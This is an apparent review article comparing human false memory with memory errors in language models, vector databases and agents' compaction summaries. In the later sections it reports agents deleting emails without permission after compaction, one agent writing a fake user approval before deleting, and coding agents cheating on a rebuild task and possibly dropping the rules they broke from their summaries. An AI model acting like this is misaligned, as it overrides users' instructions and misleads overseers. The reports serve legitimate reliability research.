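| Accurate | The original wording, with at most a minor omission | The men "escaped and hid behind some logs", without the words "to the shore" |
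| Omission | A key detail is missing and nothing replaces it | The men hear "noises" rather than the sound of paddles |
| Modification | Distinctly different wording with the same basic meaning | "My family won't know where I have gone" |
| Inference | An event that the story implies but does not state | One of the young men got into the canoe |
| Normalization | Something unfamiliar becomes more conventional | The men went on a fishing trip, not a seal hunt |
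| Incorrect placement | A detail from another part of the story | The warriors are already ghosts at the beginning |
| Importation | An entirely new element | The warriors fought with guns, not just bows and arrows |

These categories differ from everyday ideas of right and wrong. A modification counted as a distortion even though its meaning was essentially correct, so a student could understand the whole story and still get a very low accuracy score. An omission means that a student recalled a proposition without one of its details, and the category excludes propositions that the student left out altogether. Importations are the closest thing to arbitrary false additions, but even guns are plausible in a story about a war.

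Students who had slept produced an average of 3.09 accurate propositions, compared with 1.91 for those who had been awake. The sleepers also made more inferences (3.55 against 2.56) but did not import more new elements. Similarly, Mak and colleagues found that sleepers recalled more studied words from word lists without producing more intrusions.

The sleepers wrote more overall, 29.3 propositions compared with 26.4. Denis and colleagues suggest that they may have been more motivated or more willing to write down things they were unsure of. That could explain part of the increase in inferences, but probably not all of it, because the sleepers' total was 11% higher, while their number of inferences was 39% higher and their number of accurate propositions was 62% higher.

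Sleep increased only the distortions that filled gaps between events. It had no detectable effect on the other kinds, including normalization. This is a little surprising if sleep fits memories into what people already know, since turning a seal hunt into a fishing trip is a clear example of that.

Such an inference may still be correct about the events. The story never mentions the young man getting into the canoe, but he could hardly have travelled with the warriors otherwise, so this is a false addition only in the sense that the text doesn't contain it. In the coding session described earlier, "the agent read main.py before patching it" would be an equally safe inference if a summary had left that step out. "All tests passed after the patch" would be less safe, because tests can fail after a patch. Denis and colleagues' category covers anything a reader could reasonably assume, so their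 count doesn't show how many of the students' inferences were as safe as the one about the canoe.

### Retelling the story before a day awake

The averages above combine students who had written the story out soon after hearing it with students who had not. Sleep made a difference only for those who had not. Among them, the sleepers had more accurate propositions and more inferences than the people who stayed awake, and both differences were large (1.37 and 1.24 standard deviations). Among students who had written the story out, the differences were close to zero (0.11 and 0.05).

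Retelling the story early helped the people who stayed awake. Denis and colleagues compared the other groups with students who had neither slept nor retold the story. Sleep alone added 1.58 accurate propositions and 1.39 inferences, and retelling alone added 1.32 accurate propositions and 1.33 inferences. Students who did both did not differ significantly from those who did only one.

The exact sizes are uncertain because the *t*-value and standard deviation published for accuracy imply that sleep added at least 1.8 accurate propositions, not 1.58. The main pattern doesn't depend on that figure, since the direct comparisons between groups also show it.

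Denis and colleagues suggest that retelling strengthened the memory so much that sleep had nothing left to improve. They think both sleep and retelling produce inferences. But the students may have made these inferences while listening to the story or first writing it down, and sleep and retelling may only have preserved them. In the groups that wrote the story out twice, the second version had fewer propositions in total, but no category changed significantly. Most of the inferences were there within half an hour of the recording, before anyone had slept.

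Inferences may also depend on accurate memory, because an inference links two events and a person who has forgotten one of them cannot make the link. The students who neither slept nor retold the story may have made fewer inferences only because they remembered less of it. To decide between these explanations, the researchers would need to know what the students who did not retell the story remembered before the 12-hour gap, but testing them would have turned them into a retelling group.

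These results may also explain why van Rijn and colleagues found no effect of sleep on false memory, as all of their participants typed out the story before the 12-hour gap. They report that true memory of the story got worse over a day awake but not overnight. However, the people who stayed awake lost 1.2 of the 40 scored ideas, and the sleepers lost 0.8. That difference is negligible, as it was for students who had already retold "The War of the Ghosts".

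### Limits of the story evidence

Denis and colleagues had no group that listened to the story again instead of writing it out. Retelling may have helped because the students had to retrieve the story from memory, or just because they spent more time on it. The researchers also don't know whether students in the Wake groups went over the story in their heads during the day.

They did not record the students' sleep either, so they can't link the results to a sleep stage. *REM sleep and memory consolidation* (1978) found that people recalled a story less accurately after losing REM sleep, the stage with the most vivid dreams, than after losing the deepest stage of slow-wave sleep. In the overlap model, by contrast, the brain extracts common elements during slow-wave sleep. A study that recorded sleep could test whether inferences and accurate recall depend on different stages.

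The low counts are perhaps the biggest problem. An average student produced two or three accurate propositions out of 42, so a difference of one looks large in relative terms. Some other categories had even lower counts, which could hide real effects of sleep. The results also come from a single, deliberately strange story.

Another experiment of similar size found no benefit of sleep for accurate recall. Cohn-Sheehy, Delarazan and colleagues (2021), in *Narratives bridge the divide between distant events in episodic memory*, played four stories to students and had them type everything they remembered about each character 12 hours later. The 45 students who had slept and the 45 who had been awake recalled similar numbers of true details about the main characters (p = .24) and the minor ones (p = .47). These students had not retold the stories first, so retelling can't explain the difference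 from Denis and colleagues' result. The scoring might, since Cohn-Sheehy and colleagues gave credit for details in any wording and did not count inferences. Their experiment therefore doesn't test whether sleepers make more inferences.

### Retelling and compaction

The students who retold the story are a closer comparison for AI agents than the students who slept, because compaction is also a retelling and happens soon after the events. If people already fill gaps when they first write a story down, plausible additions in a model's summary don't require anything like sleep.

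The students wrote from memory, while a model has the full history in its context window when it writes the summary, so it can copy details that a person would have forgotten. But afterwards the students still had some memory of the recording, whereas the model has only the summary. People may also come to rely on their own version, since later memories can align with a person's own distorted retelling, as *The impact of insufficient sleep on the serial reproduction of information* notes.

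Repeated compaction is more like a story passing from person to person, which psychologists call *serial reproduction*. *Bartlett revisited* compared this with one person recalling the same material several times. The number of studied words recalled fell sharply when a word list passed along a chain of people, but held steady when one person recalled it repeatedly. The number of lures stayed about the same in both cases, so lures made up a growing share of the words recalled along the chain. An agent's summaries could drift towards the gist in the same way, even if no single summary added many false details, because true details would keep disappearing while plausible false ones remained.

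The experiment on insufficient sleep also used chains, but with stories. One person who was short of sleep was enough to make the retold story shorter and less detailed, but it took three in a row to degrade the account of its key event.

### Abstract shapes

Like the lure *doctor*, the false details in these stories can come from what people already knew. Some researchers therefore use abstract shapes, which have no established associations. They start with one shape, the *prototype*, and make several variants with similar outlines, filled with lines of the same color and direction. People study only the variants, and the prototype serves as the lure. If people think they have seen it, the error must come mainly from what the variants have in common, so shapes are a fairer test of the overlap model than words.

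In *Sleep Supports the Slow Abstraction of Gist from Visual Perceptual Memories*, Lutz, Diekelmann and colleagues (2017) had 28 people study 16 sets of ten shapes one evening and another 16 sets on a different morning. They tested 15 people after 20 minutes and 13 after ten hours, which included either a night's sleep or a day awake. After ten hours, people said they had seen the prototypes before about equally often whether or not they had slept, but sleep increased the number of studied shapes they were confident they remembered (p = .043).

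About a year later, 17 of the participants returned and saw pairs of shapes. One shape in each pair was new, and they had to choose the one that seemed more familiar. They did better than chance only with prototypes, and only when they had slept soon after studying the variants. They no longer recognised the studied shapes. Lutz and colleagues conclude that the first night's sleep starts a slow process of extracting the gist, whose effects show up only much later.

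Lutz and colleagues tried to trace this process in *Long‐Term Visual Gist Abstraction Independent of Post‐Encoding Sleep*, published in 2025. This time 16 people studied 40 sets of five shapes in each condition and saw every set twice. Some sets resembled their prototype more closely than others. The researchers tested half of the sets after 20 minutes and the other half after a week, so each prototype was new to participants when it appeared. After a week, people accepted prototypes almost exactly as often as shapes they had studied, and sleep gave prototypes no advantage. Combined recognition of prototypes and studied shapes declined more when people slept soon after studying (p = .037).

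Twelve people came back after a year. They recognised prototypes better than studied shapes, but did equally well with material from the Sleep and Wake conditions. The smaller sets may have made the gist harder to extract, and seeing everything twice may have made the memories strong enough to last without help from sleep. The original benefit may also have been due to chance, or the second experiment may have been too small to detect a real effect. With 12 people, it could reliably detect only a difference of at least 0.77 standard deviations, and the difference in 2017 was 0.56.

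Another problem with the one-year results in both experiments is that participants had by then seen the prototypes, once during the earlier test in the 2017 experiment and three times during tests and ratings in the later one, so recognising them was no longer a false memory. In the 2017 experiment, sleep helped both people who first saw the prototypes before going to bed and people who first saw them the next morning, so the timing of that first viewing doesn't explain the benefit. But the best evidence that false recognition of prototypes lasts comes from the one-week test.

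In both experiments, people accepted prototypes about as often as studied shapes after just 20 minutes. Either they had extracted the gist almost immediately, or the prototype looked familiar at the test because it resembled several variants they still remembered. In the second case, the false memory would not require a separate record of the gist.

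## False-memory word lists given to language models and vector databases

Researchers can come close to erasing the exact words on a list from an AI system while leaving the theme, which they cannot do with a person's memory. This lets them test whether a lure seems familiar because the exact words are no longer available.

### Models that can still read the lists

The simplest way to give a language model the DRM task is to leave the lists in its context window while it answers. In *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, de Langis, Park and colleagues (2025) put all the lists in the first message of a conversation, then asked six open-weight models about one word at a time. The models had to answer with a single letter, without written reasoning, and the researchers averaged the results over 30 versions of the prompt. In *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*,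 Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 eight lists of 15 words, then tested it on 48 words, including the eight lures.

The table shows how often each model classified a word as having been on a list. For lures and unrelated words, this classification is an error, so accuracy on them is 100% minus the figure shown.

| Model | Studied words | Lures | Unrelated words |
|---|---|---|---|
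| Gemma 2 9B | 99.8% | 20.2% | 0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 99.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.1% | 6.8% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 99.8% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Qwen2 7B | 98.3% | 31.7% | 32.8% |
| Qwen2 72B | 99.7% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 11.4% | 5.3% |

Gemma 2 9B accepted a fifth of the lures and no unrelated words, which is the pattern psychologists look for. Qwen2 7B accepted more lures, but it accepted as many unrelated words as lures, so it probably accepted words too readily regardless of theme. The three larger open-weight models accepted almost no lures, whereas people usually accept most of them. According to de Langis and colleagues, this is probably because models encode the words much more reliably than people do.

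The paper describes its experiment inconsistently. The main text mentions 12 lists and 168 questions, but the appendix prints 18 lists and a selection of test words that adds up to 162 questions. With at most 18 different lures, the smaller differences between models don't mean much.

Cao and colleagues describe GPT-4.1's errors as highly consistent with human false memory, which seems too strong. The model wrongly accepted 11% of the lures, or about one of the eight in each test. That is only six percentage points above its error rate for other unstudied words. Two smaller models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, rejected every lure, though the researchers ran each only once.

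In a larger comparison, *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 54 open-weight models and found much more false recognition. The models accepted 45% of the lures on average, compared with 77% for the people in the original human study. Many of the models could hardly do the task, and only 21 accepted studied words significantly more often than words that were not on the lists. But those 21 accepted lures about 40 percentage points more often than unrelated words, close to the 46 points for people. Among the nine models with at least 27 billion parameters, the gap was about 35 points. Warning the models about lures lowered their acceptance of them by only five points, about as much as in people.

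This is hard to reconcile with the near-perfect scores of the larger models in the table, though differences in the studies' models, lists or instructions could explain it. The lists in *CogBattery* must have been in the models' context windows, since they couldn't have been stored anywhere else. So a model may not use the exact words even when they are available to it.

Cao and colleagues found the same weakness in a harder test. GPT-4.1 read 980 made-up facts, each pairing an object with a location, and then judged 1,960 pairs. Half of these pairs were false, made by recombining objects and locations from the facts it had read. It recognised at least 97% of the true pairs, however many other facts shared the same object or location. But it accepted 17% of the false pairs when each object and location had appeared in one fact, and 53% when each had appeared in 20. It also accepted more false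 pairs as the test went on and earlier questions and answers filled the context window, rising from 13% near the start to 65% near the end.

An agent's history probably resembles these facts more than a DRM list, because the same files, functions and tests recur in many combinations. A model could correctly identify that the agent patched *main.py* and that a test failed, but wrongly accept that the test failed after that patch, even with the whole history in its context window.

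### How an embedding memory accepts a lure

Agents can also keep records outside the context window and search them by meaning. An *embedding* model converts each word or passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, and gives texts with similar meanings vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and decreases as the angle grows.

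A vector-based memory stores the vectors of the studied words. To test whether a word was on the list, it computes the word's vector and compares it with each stored vector or with their average. If the similarity reaches a threshold, the memory classifies the word as studied.

The vectors for *bed*, *rest*, *tired* and *dream* differ from one another, but they are all fairly close to the vector for *sleep*. If the memory compares test words with the average of the list, *sleep* may score higher than a listed word that fits the theme less well, such as *bed*. A threshold low enough to accept *bed* would then also accept *sleep*.

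### The lure-inseparability theorem

Barman, Starenky and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Meaning*, turned this observation into a theorem with two assumptions. The first concerns the scoring rule. Each item *x* has a vector φ(*x*), the question supplies a vector *w*, and the memory computes

*f*(*x*) = *w* · φ(*x*)

It accepts *x* if this score is at least a threshold τ. The rule may also apply any increasing function to the score, since this doesn't change how the items rank.

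The second assumption is that the lure *c* lies close to a weighted average of the studied words *x*₁ to *x*ₙ:

φ(*c*) = *a*₁φ(*x*₁) + … + *a*ₙφ(*x*ₙ) + ε

The weights *a*₁ to *a*ₙ are nonnegative and add up to 1. The remainder ε has length at most δ, so the lure is at most δ away from the weighted average.

Now suppose that every studied word clears the threshold by at least a margin *m*. The lure's score is

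*f*(*c*) = *a*₁*f*(*x*₁) + … + *a*ₙ*f*(*x*ₙ) + *w* · ε

The first part is a weighted average of scores that are all at least τ + *m*, so it is at least τ + *m* too. The last term can lower the total by no more than δ, provided that *w* has a length of at most 1, which the proof uses without stating it. Therefore

*f*(*c*) ≥ τ + *m* − δ

and the memory accepts the lure whenever δ is smaller than *m*. If δ is zero, no threshold can accept all the studied words and reject the lure. For example, a lure exactly halfway between two studied words that score 0.90 and 0.94 scores 0.92, so any threshold that lets in both words also lets in the lure.

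The proof is short and sound, but it covers only one class of memory. *The Price of Meaning* acknowledges that the proof does not apply to a system that also has an exact record or a separate way to check its answers. It also does not apply to a memory that scores a test word by its closest match among the stored words, because no single vector *w* can produce that score. In such a memory, only studied words, and not lures, have a similarity score of exactly 1, because each studied word matches its own stored copy.

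### False-alarm rates in four kinds of memory

Barman and colleagues tested several systems on the 24 published DRM lists, each with 15 words and one lure.

| Memory | Lures accepted |
|---|---|
| Vector database | 58.3% (14 of 24) |
| Graph memory, which links records with similar vectors | 20.8% (5 of 24) |
| Keyword search | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B reading the list | 0% |
| People, as cited in the paper | about 55% |

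The graph may explain little of the difference between the first two systems. They used different embedding models and thresholds, and according to the method description, both compared the test word with the average of the list. Barman and colleagues attribute the difference to the thresholds and to how tightly each embedding model clusters related words.

Keyword search matches exact words, so a search for *sleep* does not return a list that lacks the word. But it often misses relevant records that use different words. Its results agreed with those of a search by meaning for only 15.5% of queries.

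The language model avoided the error because the list was in its context window. Qwen2.5-7B is a small model, so one might expect larger ones to do at least as well, although the results in *CogBattery* are a reason for caution. A single list of 15 words is also an easy test. In another experiment by the same team, Qwen2.5-7B retrieved facts almost perfectly when its context window contained fewer than 100 similar facts, but almost always failed when it contained more than 200.

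#### The comparison with people

Barman and colleagues emphasise how closely the vector database seems to match people, but there were only 24 lures. Each one changes the rate by about four percentage points, and the 95% interval for 14 out of 24 is about 39% to 76%.

The human figure may also be the wrong comparison. It matches Roediger and McDermott's rate for false *recall*, but the database test is closer to recognition, because the words are presented to the database. The database's rate is close to the 60% that Chang and colleagues found for false recognition, but far below the 84% in Roediger and McDermott's first experiment.

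#### The threshold

An earlier paper by the same team, *The Geometry of Forgetting* (Barman, Starenky and colleagues, 2026), reports the same rate of 58.3% with the same embedding model, BGE-large, but gives the threshold as 0.82 instead of the later paper's 0.864. Both papers say that the memory accepted no unrelated words at the threshold used. The researchers therefore did not adjust the threshold to match the human rate, but the result still depends on which unrelated words they included. A more closely related word among them could have forced the threshold up and reduced the number of lures accepted.

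Different scoring methods could explain the two thresholds. The later paper compares test words with the average of the list. The earlier paper reports a similarity of 1.000 for studied words, which suggests it compared each word with its own stored copy. If so, both methods accepted exactly 14 lures by coincidence. The later paper says its rate matches the earlier rate exactly but doesn't explain the change of threshold. It also says the researchers tried thresholds in steps of 0.01, which would not include 0.864.

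A similarity threshold of 0.9 would avoid the error on the four lists that the earlier paper prints in full. It would accept every studied word and reject all four lures, which have similarities between 0.819 and 0.835. This works only because the test repeats the studied words exactly, so they score 1. A user who asks an agent whether the tests passed will rarely use the wording of the original record, so even a true match would usually score below 1.

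#### Whether the theorem explains the result

*The Price of Meaning* reports that all 24 lures satisfy the theorem's condition, with δ smaller than the margin *m*. If that were true for the score and threshold used in the recognition test, the database would have accepted all 24. It accepted 14, so the researchers must have checked the condition with a different score or threshold.

A rough calculation supports this. If all vectors have length 1, δ is at least 1 minus the lure's highest similarity to any studied word. For the four lists above, δ is at least 0.165, assuming the printed similarities are each lure's highest. No score can exceed 1, so at a threshold of 0.864 the margin *m* is at most 0.136. These lures fail the condition because *m* is smaller than δ.

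The theorem therefore does not explain the rate of 58.3%. The experiment shows that lures lie much closer to the studied words than unrelated words do, close enough to cause many false acceptances when the threshold is low. But "inevitable" is too strong a word for these errors, which the database made on 14 of the 24 lists.

### Taking away the exact record

The systems in these comparisons differ in many ways besides whether they keep the exact words. In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test by removing the exact record from a single model.

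The researchers used *hybrid* models, which store their context in two forms. The first is a cache with an entry for every token, which the model can search for a particular word. The second is a *recurrent state*, a block of numbers that the model updates with each token. Its size is fixed, so a longer text has to fit into the same space. The researchers let a model read a list of eight to ten words, deleted one of the two stores, and then asked it, for example, whether the exact word *sleep* had been in the list.

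None of the six models accepted any lures when both stores were intact. The next table shows the results after the researchers deleted one of the stores.

| Model | Studied words, recurrent state only | Lures, recurrent state only | Unrelated words, recurrent state only | Lures, cache only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 98% | 87% | 10% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 93% | 89% | 1% | 1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 48% | 29% | 1% | 29% |
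| Falcon-H1-3B | 72% | 45% | 0% | 5% |
| Falcon-H1-7B | 99% | 99% | 18% | 60% |
| Falcon-H1-34B | 100% | 72% | 0% | 32% |

Without the cache, Qwen3.5-4B behaved much like Roediger and McDermott's students, who accepted lures almost as often as studied words. Every model accepted far more lures than unrelated words, so the recurrent state evidently preserved the theme of the list, but it preserved much less about the exact words. On separate tests of recalling a particular item from a list or dictionary, models with only the recurrent state almost never gave the right answer.

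Falcon-H1-34B kept some information about individual words, since it accepted all the studied words but only 72% of the lures. The models also made errors by combining parts of words, so a model that had read *sunflower* and *moonlight* might accept *sunlight*. With only its recurrent state, Qwen3.5-4B accepted 32% of such combinations, compared with 18% or 5% when the list contained just one of the two parts.

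Deleting part of a model's memory puts it in a state that never occurs in normal use, which could itself cause errors. The last column suggests that it sometimes did. With the cache alone, Falcon-H1-7B accepted 60% of lures but also 56% of unrelated words. Lures were also a problem for the two largest models with only the cache, although the researchers ran each with just one random seed. The evidence is clearest for Qwen3.5-4B, Qwen3.5-9B and Falcon-H1-3B, which accepted between 0% and 5% of lures with the cache and between 45% and 89% without it.

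In these three models, the false memories appeared when the exact record was gone and only a compressed one remained. Compaction also removes the full history from an agent's context window, but it leaves a text summary, which can preserve a file name or an error message word for word if the summarizing model copies it.

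## What model-written summaries of an agent's history lose, alter and add

A model that summarizes a long history can copy only a small part of it and has to describe or drop the rest. Tirmazi and colleagues tested how this affects answers to questions about exact details. They had Anthropic's compaction service summarize a list of 15,000 web addresses, then asked whether particular addresses had been on it.

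### A compacted list of web addresses

The addresses came from a public dataset that mixes ordinary websites with fraudulent and malicious ones, and the list took up about 500,000 tokens. The researchers asked Claude Opus 4.8 to summarize the list in any form that kept errors low, and told it that every later question would ask whether a given address was on the list. They then asked the model 200 yes-or-no questions, each in a separate request with only the summary available. Half the questions were about addresses from the list and half were about other addresses from the same dataset. The researchers ran the test with three random seeds, each with a different list and different questions.

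| Run | Listed addresses rejected (false negatives) | Unlisted addresses accepted (false positives) | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 42 | 97% | 4% | 0.505 |
| Seed 43 | 79% | 28% | 0.535 |
| Seed 44 | 63% | 48% | 0.555 |
| Full list in the context window | 4% | 0% | 0.02 |

Over the three runs, the model working from summaries accepted 61 of the 300 listed addresses and 80 of the 300 unlisted ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The summaries were useless for telling listed addresses from unlisted ones, since the model did no better than random guessing, which gives an error rate of 50%. With the full list in its context window, the same model got only 2% of the answers wrong, so the information was lost during compaction.

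Each summary was about 1,800 characters long, enough for roughly 30 addresses of average length. A Bloom filter, a compact data structure, of the same size would have given wrong answers only about a third of the time, so lack of space doesn't fully explain the result. Opus 4.8 wrote that it could not store the list and described its general character: fake PayPal and bank pages, malware files, genealogy sites, and many pages about Montreal and hockey. In all three summaries it proposed to judge new addresses by how well they matched this description, and in two it planned to lean towards yes for addresses that fit and towards no for clean, well-known ones. It put the size of the list at "8,000+" in one summary and "tens of thousands" in another.

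This looks a lot like gist-based recognition. A person who remembers only that a list contained names of trees has no reason to reject *maple*, and a model that has only this description has no reason to reject a new address about hockey in Montreal. The false details arose when the model used a summary to answer a question, rather than in the summary itself. Similarly, a person may accept a lure only when it appears on the test.

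But the experiment can't prove that the model judged addresses this way. All the unlisted addresses came from the same dataset as the listed ones, so there were no unrelated items, such as recipe titles, to compare them with. If the model had accepted unlisted addresses far more often than recipe titles, that would have been evidence that it relied on the theme. Tirmazi and colleagues also don't report whether the addresses it accepted were the ones that best matched its description.

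Another problem is that Opus 4.8 had to answer yes or no. It had written in every summary that it would make mistakes, but it could not answer "I don't know", so a wrong answer could be a guess rather than a false memory. The share of yes answers rose from under 4% in the first run to over 40% in the third. The advice to lean towards yes, which was missing from the first summary, may have caused the increase, but three runs are too few to tell.

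A closer equivalent of the DRM task would place themed word lists in a long history, compact that history, and then test the model with studied words, lures and unrelated words. None of the studies reviewed here did this. The lists would have to be long or numerous, since a model could copy a single list of 15 words into its summary.

### Omissions

Omissions are the best-documented errors in summaries, partly because they are the easiest to measure. Researchers can put a detail in a history and check whether it is still in the summary. A score on the finished task is a poor substitute for such checks because, as *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) points out, it averages over everything the summary lost and doesn't show which later question will fail.

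According to Zahn and Chana's *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026), compaction loses exact numbers, exceptions and fine distinctions first. In their example, a summary keeps the gist of the data, that the cancer drug erlotinib is effective against several related enzymes, but omits the measurements that show how much its effect differs from one enzyme to another.

#### Side constraints

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied the omission of *side constraints*, which are instructions about how to carry out a task that continue to apply as the session goes on, such as a request to see every email before the agent sends it. An agent that loses a side constraint still has the same goal, but it may pursue that goal in ways the user has forbidden.

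The researchers wrote 15 side constraints, such as always searching the web before answering or never writing the user's phone number into a file. They added one constraint at a time to the first user message of a history of about 100,000 tokens, then had several models summarize the history. GPT-5.4 judged whether each summary still included the constraint. A person who checked 50 of these judgments agreed with all of them.

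The table shows how often each model kept the constraint. The Anthropic prompt makes a general request for the current state, next steps and anything else that would help. The Pi prompt, which the open-source assistant OpenClaw uses, has a separate section for constraints and preferences.

| Summarizing model and prompt | Tool-use sessions | Research sessions | Chat sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, Anthropic prompt | 2.1% | 1.1% | 3.3% |
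| Gemma-4-E4B, Anthropic prompt | 12.5% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic prompt | 18.5% | 8.4% | 1.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Pi prompt | 36.3% | 19.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic prompt | 53.7% | 26.0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Pi prompt | 88.4% | 98.0% | 6.7% |

GPT-5.4-mini had longer histories of about 220,000 tokens, so its results are not directly comparable with the others. Wang and colleagues report that the systems kept 17% of the constraints on average. This figure includes two methods that don't write summaries and kept almost nothing. One keeps only the last five turns, and the other deletes individual tokens. The model-written summaries in the table kept about 23% on average, but their results range from 0% to 98%, so neither average is a good guide to how much a particular agent will keep.

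The chat sessions were also rather artificial. To make each one long enough, the researchers joined an average of 128 separate conversations, with the constraint at the start of the first. A summarizer might reasonably treat the constraint as part of a conversation that had ended, although it explicitly covered the rest of the session. The researchers therefore also tested 126 constraints that people had written in real software requests, using the sessions in which coding agents had worked on those requests. No system kept more than 28.6% of these constraints.

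In the tool-use sessions, retention reached about 90% when the history was 10,000 tokens long, and fell as the history grew. The summaries stayed at a few hundred tokens, so longer histories left less space for each detail. But the constraints weren't especially hard to recognize, since a small model that read only the user's messages and kept a separate list of constraints retained 90% to 95% of them.

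Agents ignore such instructions even without compaction, because an instruction buried in a long history loses much of its effect. Wang and colleagues also had gpt-oss-120b choose between an action that followed the constraint and one that broke it. With the full history in its context window, the model chose correctly only 59% to 71% of the time, compared with 46% to 51% when there was no constraint. When the researchers placed the constraint directly after the summary, the model chose correctly at least 93% of the time.

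#### Deleted emails

In another experiment, gpt-oss-120b worked as an email assistant with an inbox of 460 messages. The user asked which ones it would delete and told it not to act until instructed. The researchers compacted each of 20 sessions once it passed 100,000 tokens, then continued it five times, using a different neutral message each time, such as "Keep going."

The agent deleted no emails before compaction, but afterwards it deleted emails in 30 of the 100 continuations. It did so in 28 (37%) of the 75 continuations that started from a summary without the instruction to wait, compared with 2 of the 25 where the summary included it. These rates are rough because the 100 continuations share only 20 summaries.

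Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of continuations with deletions from 30 to 13. In one of the remaining cases, the agent itself wrote something resembling the user's approval and then deleted an email. Checking the summary would not have caught this false addition, because it was not in the summary.

Wang and colleagues modeled the experiment on an incident from February 2026. Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, posted that she had told her OpenClaw agent to confirm before acting and then watched it delete her inbox. The agent reportedly began deleting emails after the size of the inbox triggered compaction. The experiment makes it plausible that compaction dropped her instruction, but one user's account can't show how common such losses are.

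#### Coding agents

Stronger models also lose rules, though some lose far fewer than others. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) asked agents to rebuild an existing program from its documentation and behavior. The first message contained three rules: the agent must not copy the existing program, must not use the internet, and must write an original program rather than one that wraps or derives from the existing one. Another model then checked each summary for missing rules.

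On average, GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.73 of the three rules per summary, GPT-5.4 dropped 1.76, and Claude Opus 4.6 dropped 0.51. They dropped these rules even though the summarization prompt explicitly asked for constraints that should persist. Losses grew with repeated compaction, from about 0.9 missing rules in the first summary of a run to 1.9 in the tenth. Some of that rise may come from the changing mix of runs, because only runs with many compactions contribute to the later figures.

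In these runs, agents began cheating before the first compaction, so losing the rules from the summaries can't explain why they started. Salle and colleagues suggest that cheating may instead have led agents to leave the rules out, since an agent that is already breaking a rule has little reason to restate it in a summary.

The losses hardly affected the agents' scores. The researchers triggered compaction for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 at points from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens and found no meaningful change in performance. They think the agents could recover most of what they needed by rereading their own files. A rule against using the internet isn't in those files, but an agent can complete the task without knowing the rule.

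The same difference appeared in 44 real coding sessions with Claude Code. Salle and colleagues extracted 269 constraints from the users' messages and found that 81% were still in the next summary, or about 75% according to a second judge. The summaries dropped 6% of the requirements about what to build, but 36% of the instructions about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone.

These results are much better than the 17% in Wang and colleagues' main experiment. Part of the gap comes from what the researchers counted. About a third of the constraints in the real sessions described features to build, which are part of the task and so don't count as side constraints. But the summaries also kept nearly two thirds of the instructions about how to work, which the difference in counting doesn't explain. Real sessions are more coherent than histories stitched together from unrelated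 parts, and the models may also have been stronger. The rate of omission depends on the model, the prompt and the session, but summaries seem more likely to omit instructions about how to work than descriptions of the product.

### Alterations

An altered detail can be harder to notice than an omission because the summary still covers the subject. There is less evidence on alterations than on omissions, and most of it comes from researchers who traced failed tasks back to the summary.

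*Prune the Summary, Not the History* (Min and Chen, 2026) used GPT-5.6 Luna and OpenClaw's summarization prompt. The agent attempted 90 tasks three times each in AppWorld, a benchmark with simulated apps and users. It failed in 44 of the 270 runs, nine of which involved a faulty task that no method could solve. In 29 of the other 35, the agent caused the failure by acting on a specific entry in a summary.

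In the most common pattern, seen in 15 runs, a constraint changed meaning. In one task, the user asked the agent to reply to a friend with the movie titles the friend had requested. The model turned this into a plan to send "the comma-separated movie list", and the agent sent every title in the user's notes, including ones the friend hadn't asked for.

In another task, the user wanted a copy of the previous day's habit log, changed to show that they had not meditated today. The log recorded each habit as a yes or a no, so the agent should have changed the meditation entry to "no". Instead, the model wrote in its summary that it had decided to leave meditation out, and the agent deleted the line. The agent failed in two of three runs but succeeded in the third with the same statement in its summary, so the alteration made the error more likely but not certain.

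Both changes fit the gist of the request. The summary was still about the right list or log, and only the condition that made the request specific was missing or different. Similarly, in one of Wang and colleagues' inbox sessions, the user had asked for suggestions, but the model described the task in its summary as deleting promotional and spam emails. The agent then deleted ten messages.

Tracing failures backwards will mostly find errors that fit the gist, even if the summaries contain others, because an agent is more likely to act on a plausible error than on an absurd one. The 35 failed runs came from just ten task scenarios, and language models did the annotation. When Min and Chen counted each combination of scenario and failure pattern only once, 15 of 19 failures followed a summary entry, which is close to the original proportion.

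A summary usually contains the agent's plan, so many *successful* actions presumably carry out an entry too. The link between entries and failures therefore doesn't prove that the entries caused the failures. More telling, the agent's tool results didn't support 22 of the 29 entries and contradicted three. Deleting unsupported entries also made agents more reliable in later tests, which suggests that some of these entries did harm.

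### False additions

Min and Chen also give the most detailed count of possible false additions. They split 667 summaries into 26,881 entries and used a separate model, Jev, to judge whether each entry had a source in the agent's tool results or the previous summary. Jev found no source for 17.9% of the entries, and this proportion varied widely between sections of the summary.

| Section of the summary | Entries | No source found |
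|---|---|---|
| Exact identifiers | 14,444 | 3.4% |
| Constraints and rules | 4,183 | 11.1% |
| Decisions | 4,270 | 21.0% |
| Open to-do items | 2,600 | 67.7% |
| Pending user requests | 1,384 | 86.1% |

The 17.9% includes entries that the model did not invent. The user's original instruction did not count as a source, because it stays in the agent's context window after compaction. An accurate restatement of what the user wanted could therefore have no source, which helps to explain the 86.1% for pending requests. A plan for the next step has no source in past results either, but it isn't false. Jev also recognized only 64.2% of the entries that had a source, according to a comparison with annotated examples, so all these percentages are upper limits.

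Min and Chen also found that entries without a source were almost as accurate as entries with one (90.6% correct, compared with 92.2%). If these rates hold for all the summaries, about 8% of the entries were incorrect, and most of those had a source. An entry with a source can still be wrong because the model can draw the wrong conclusion from a real result.

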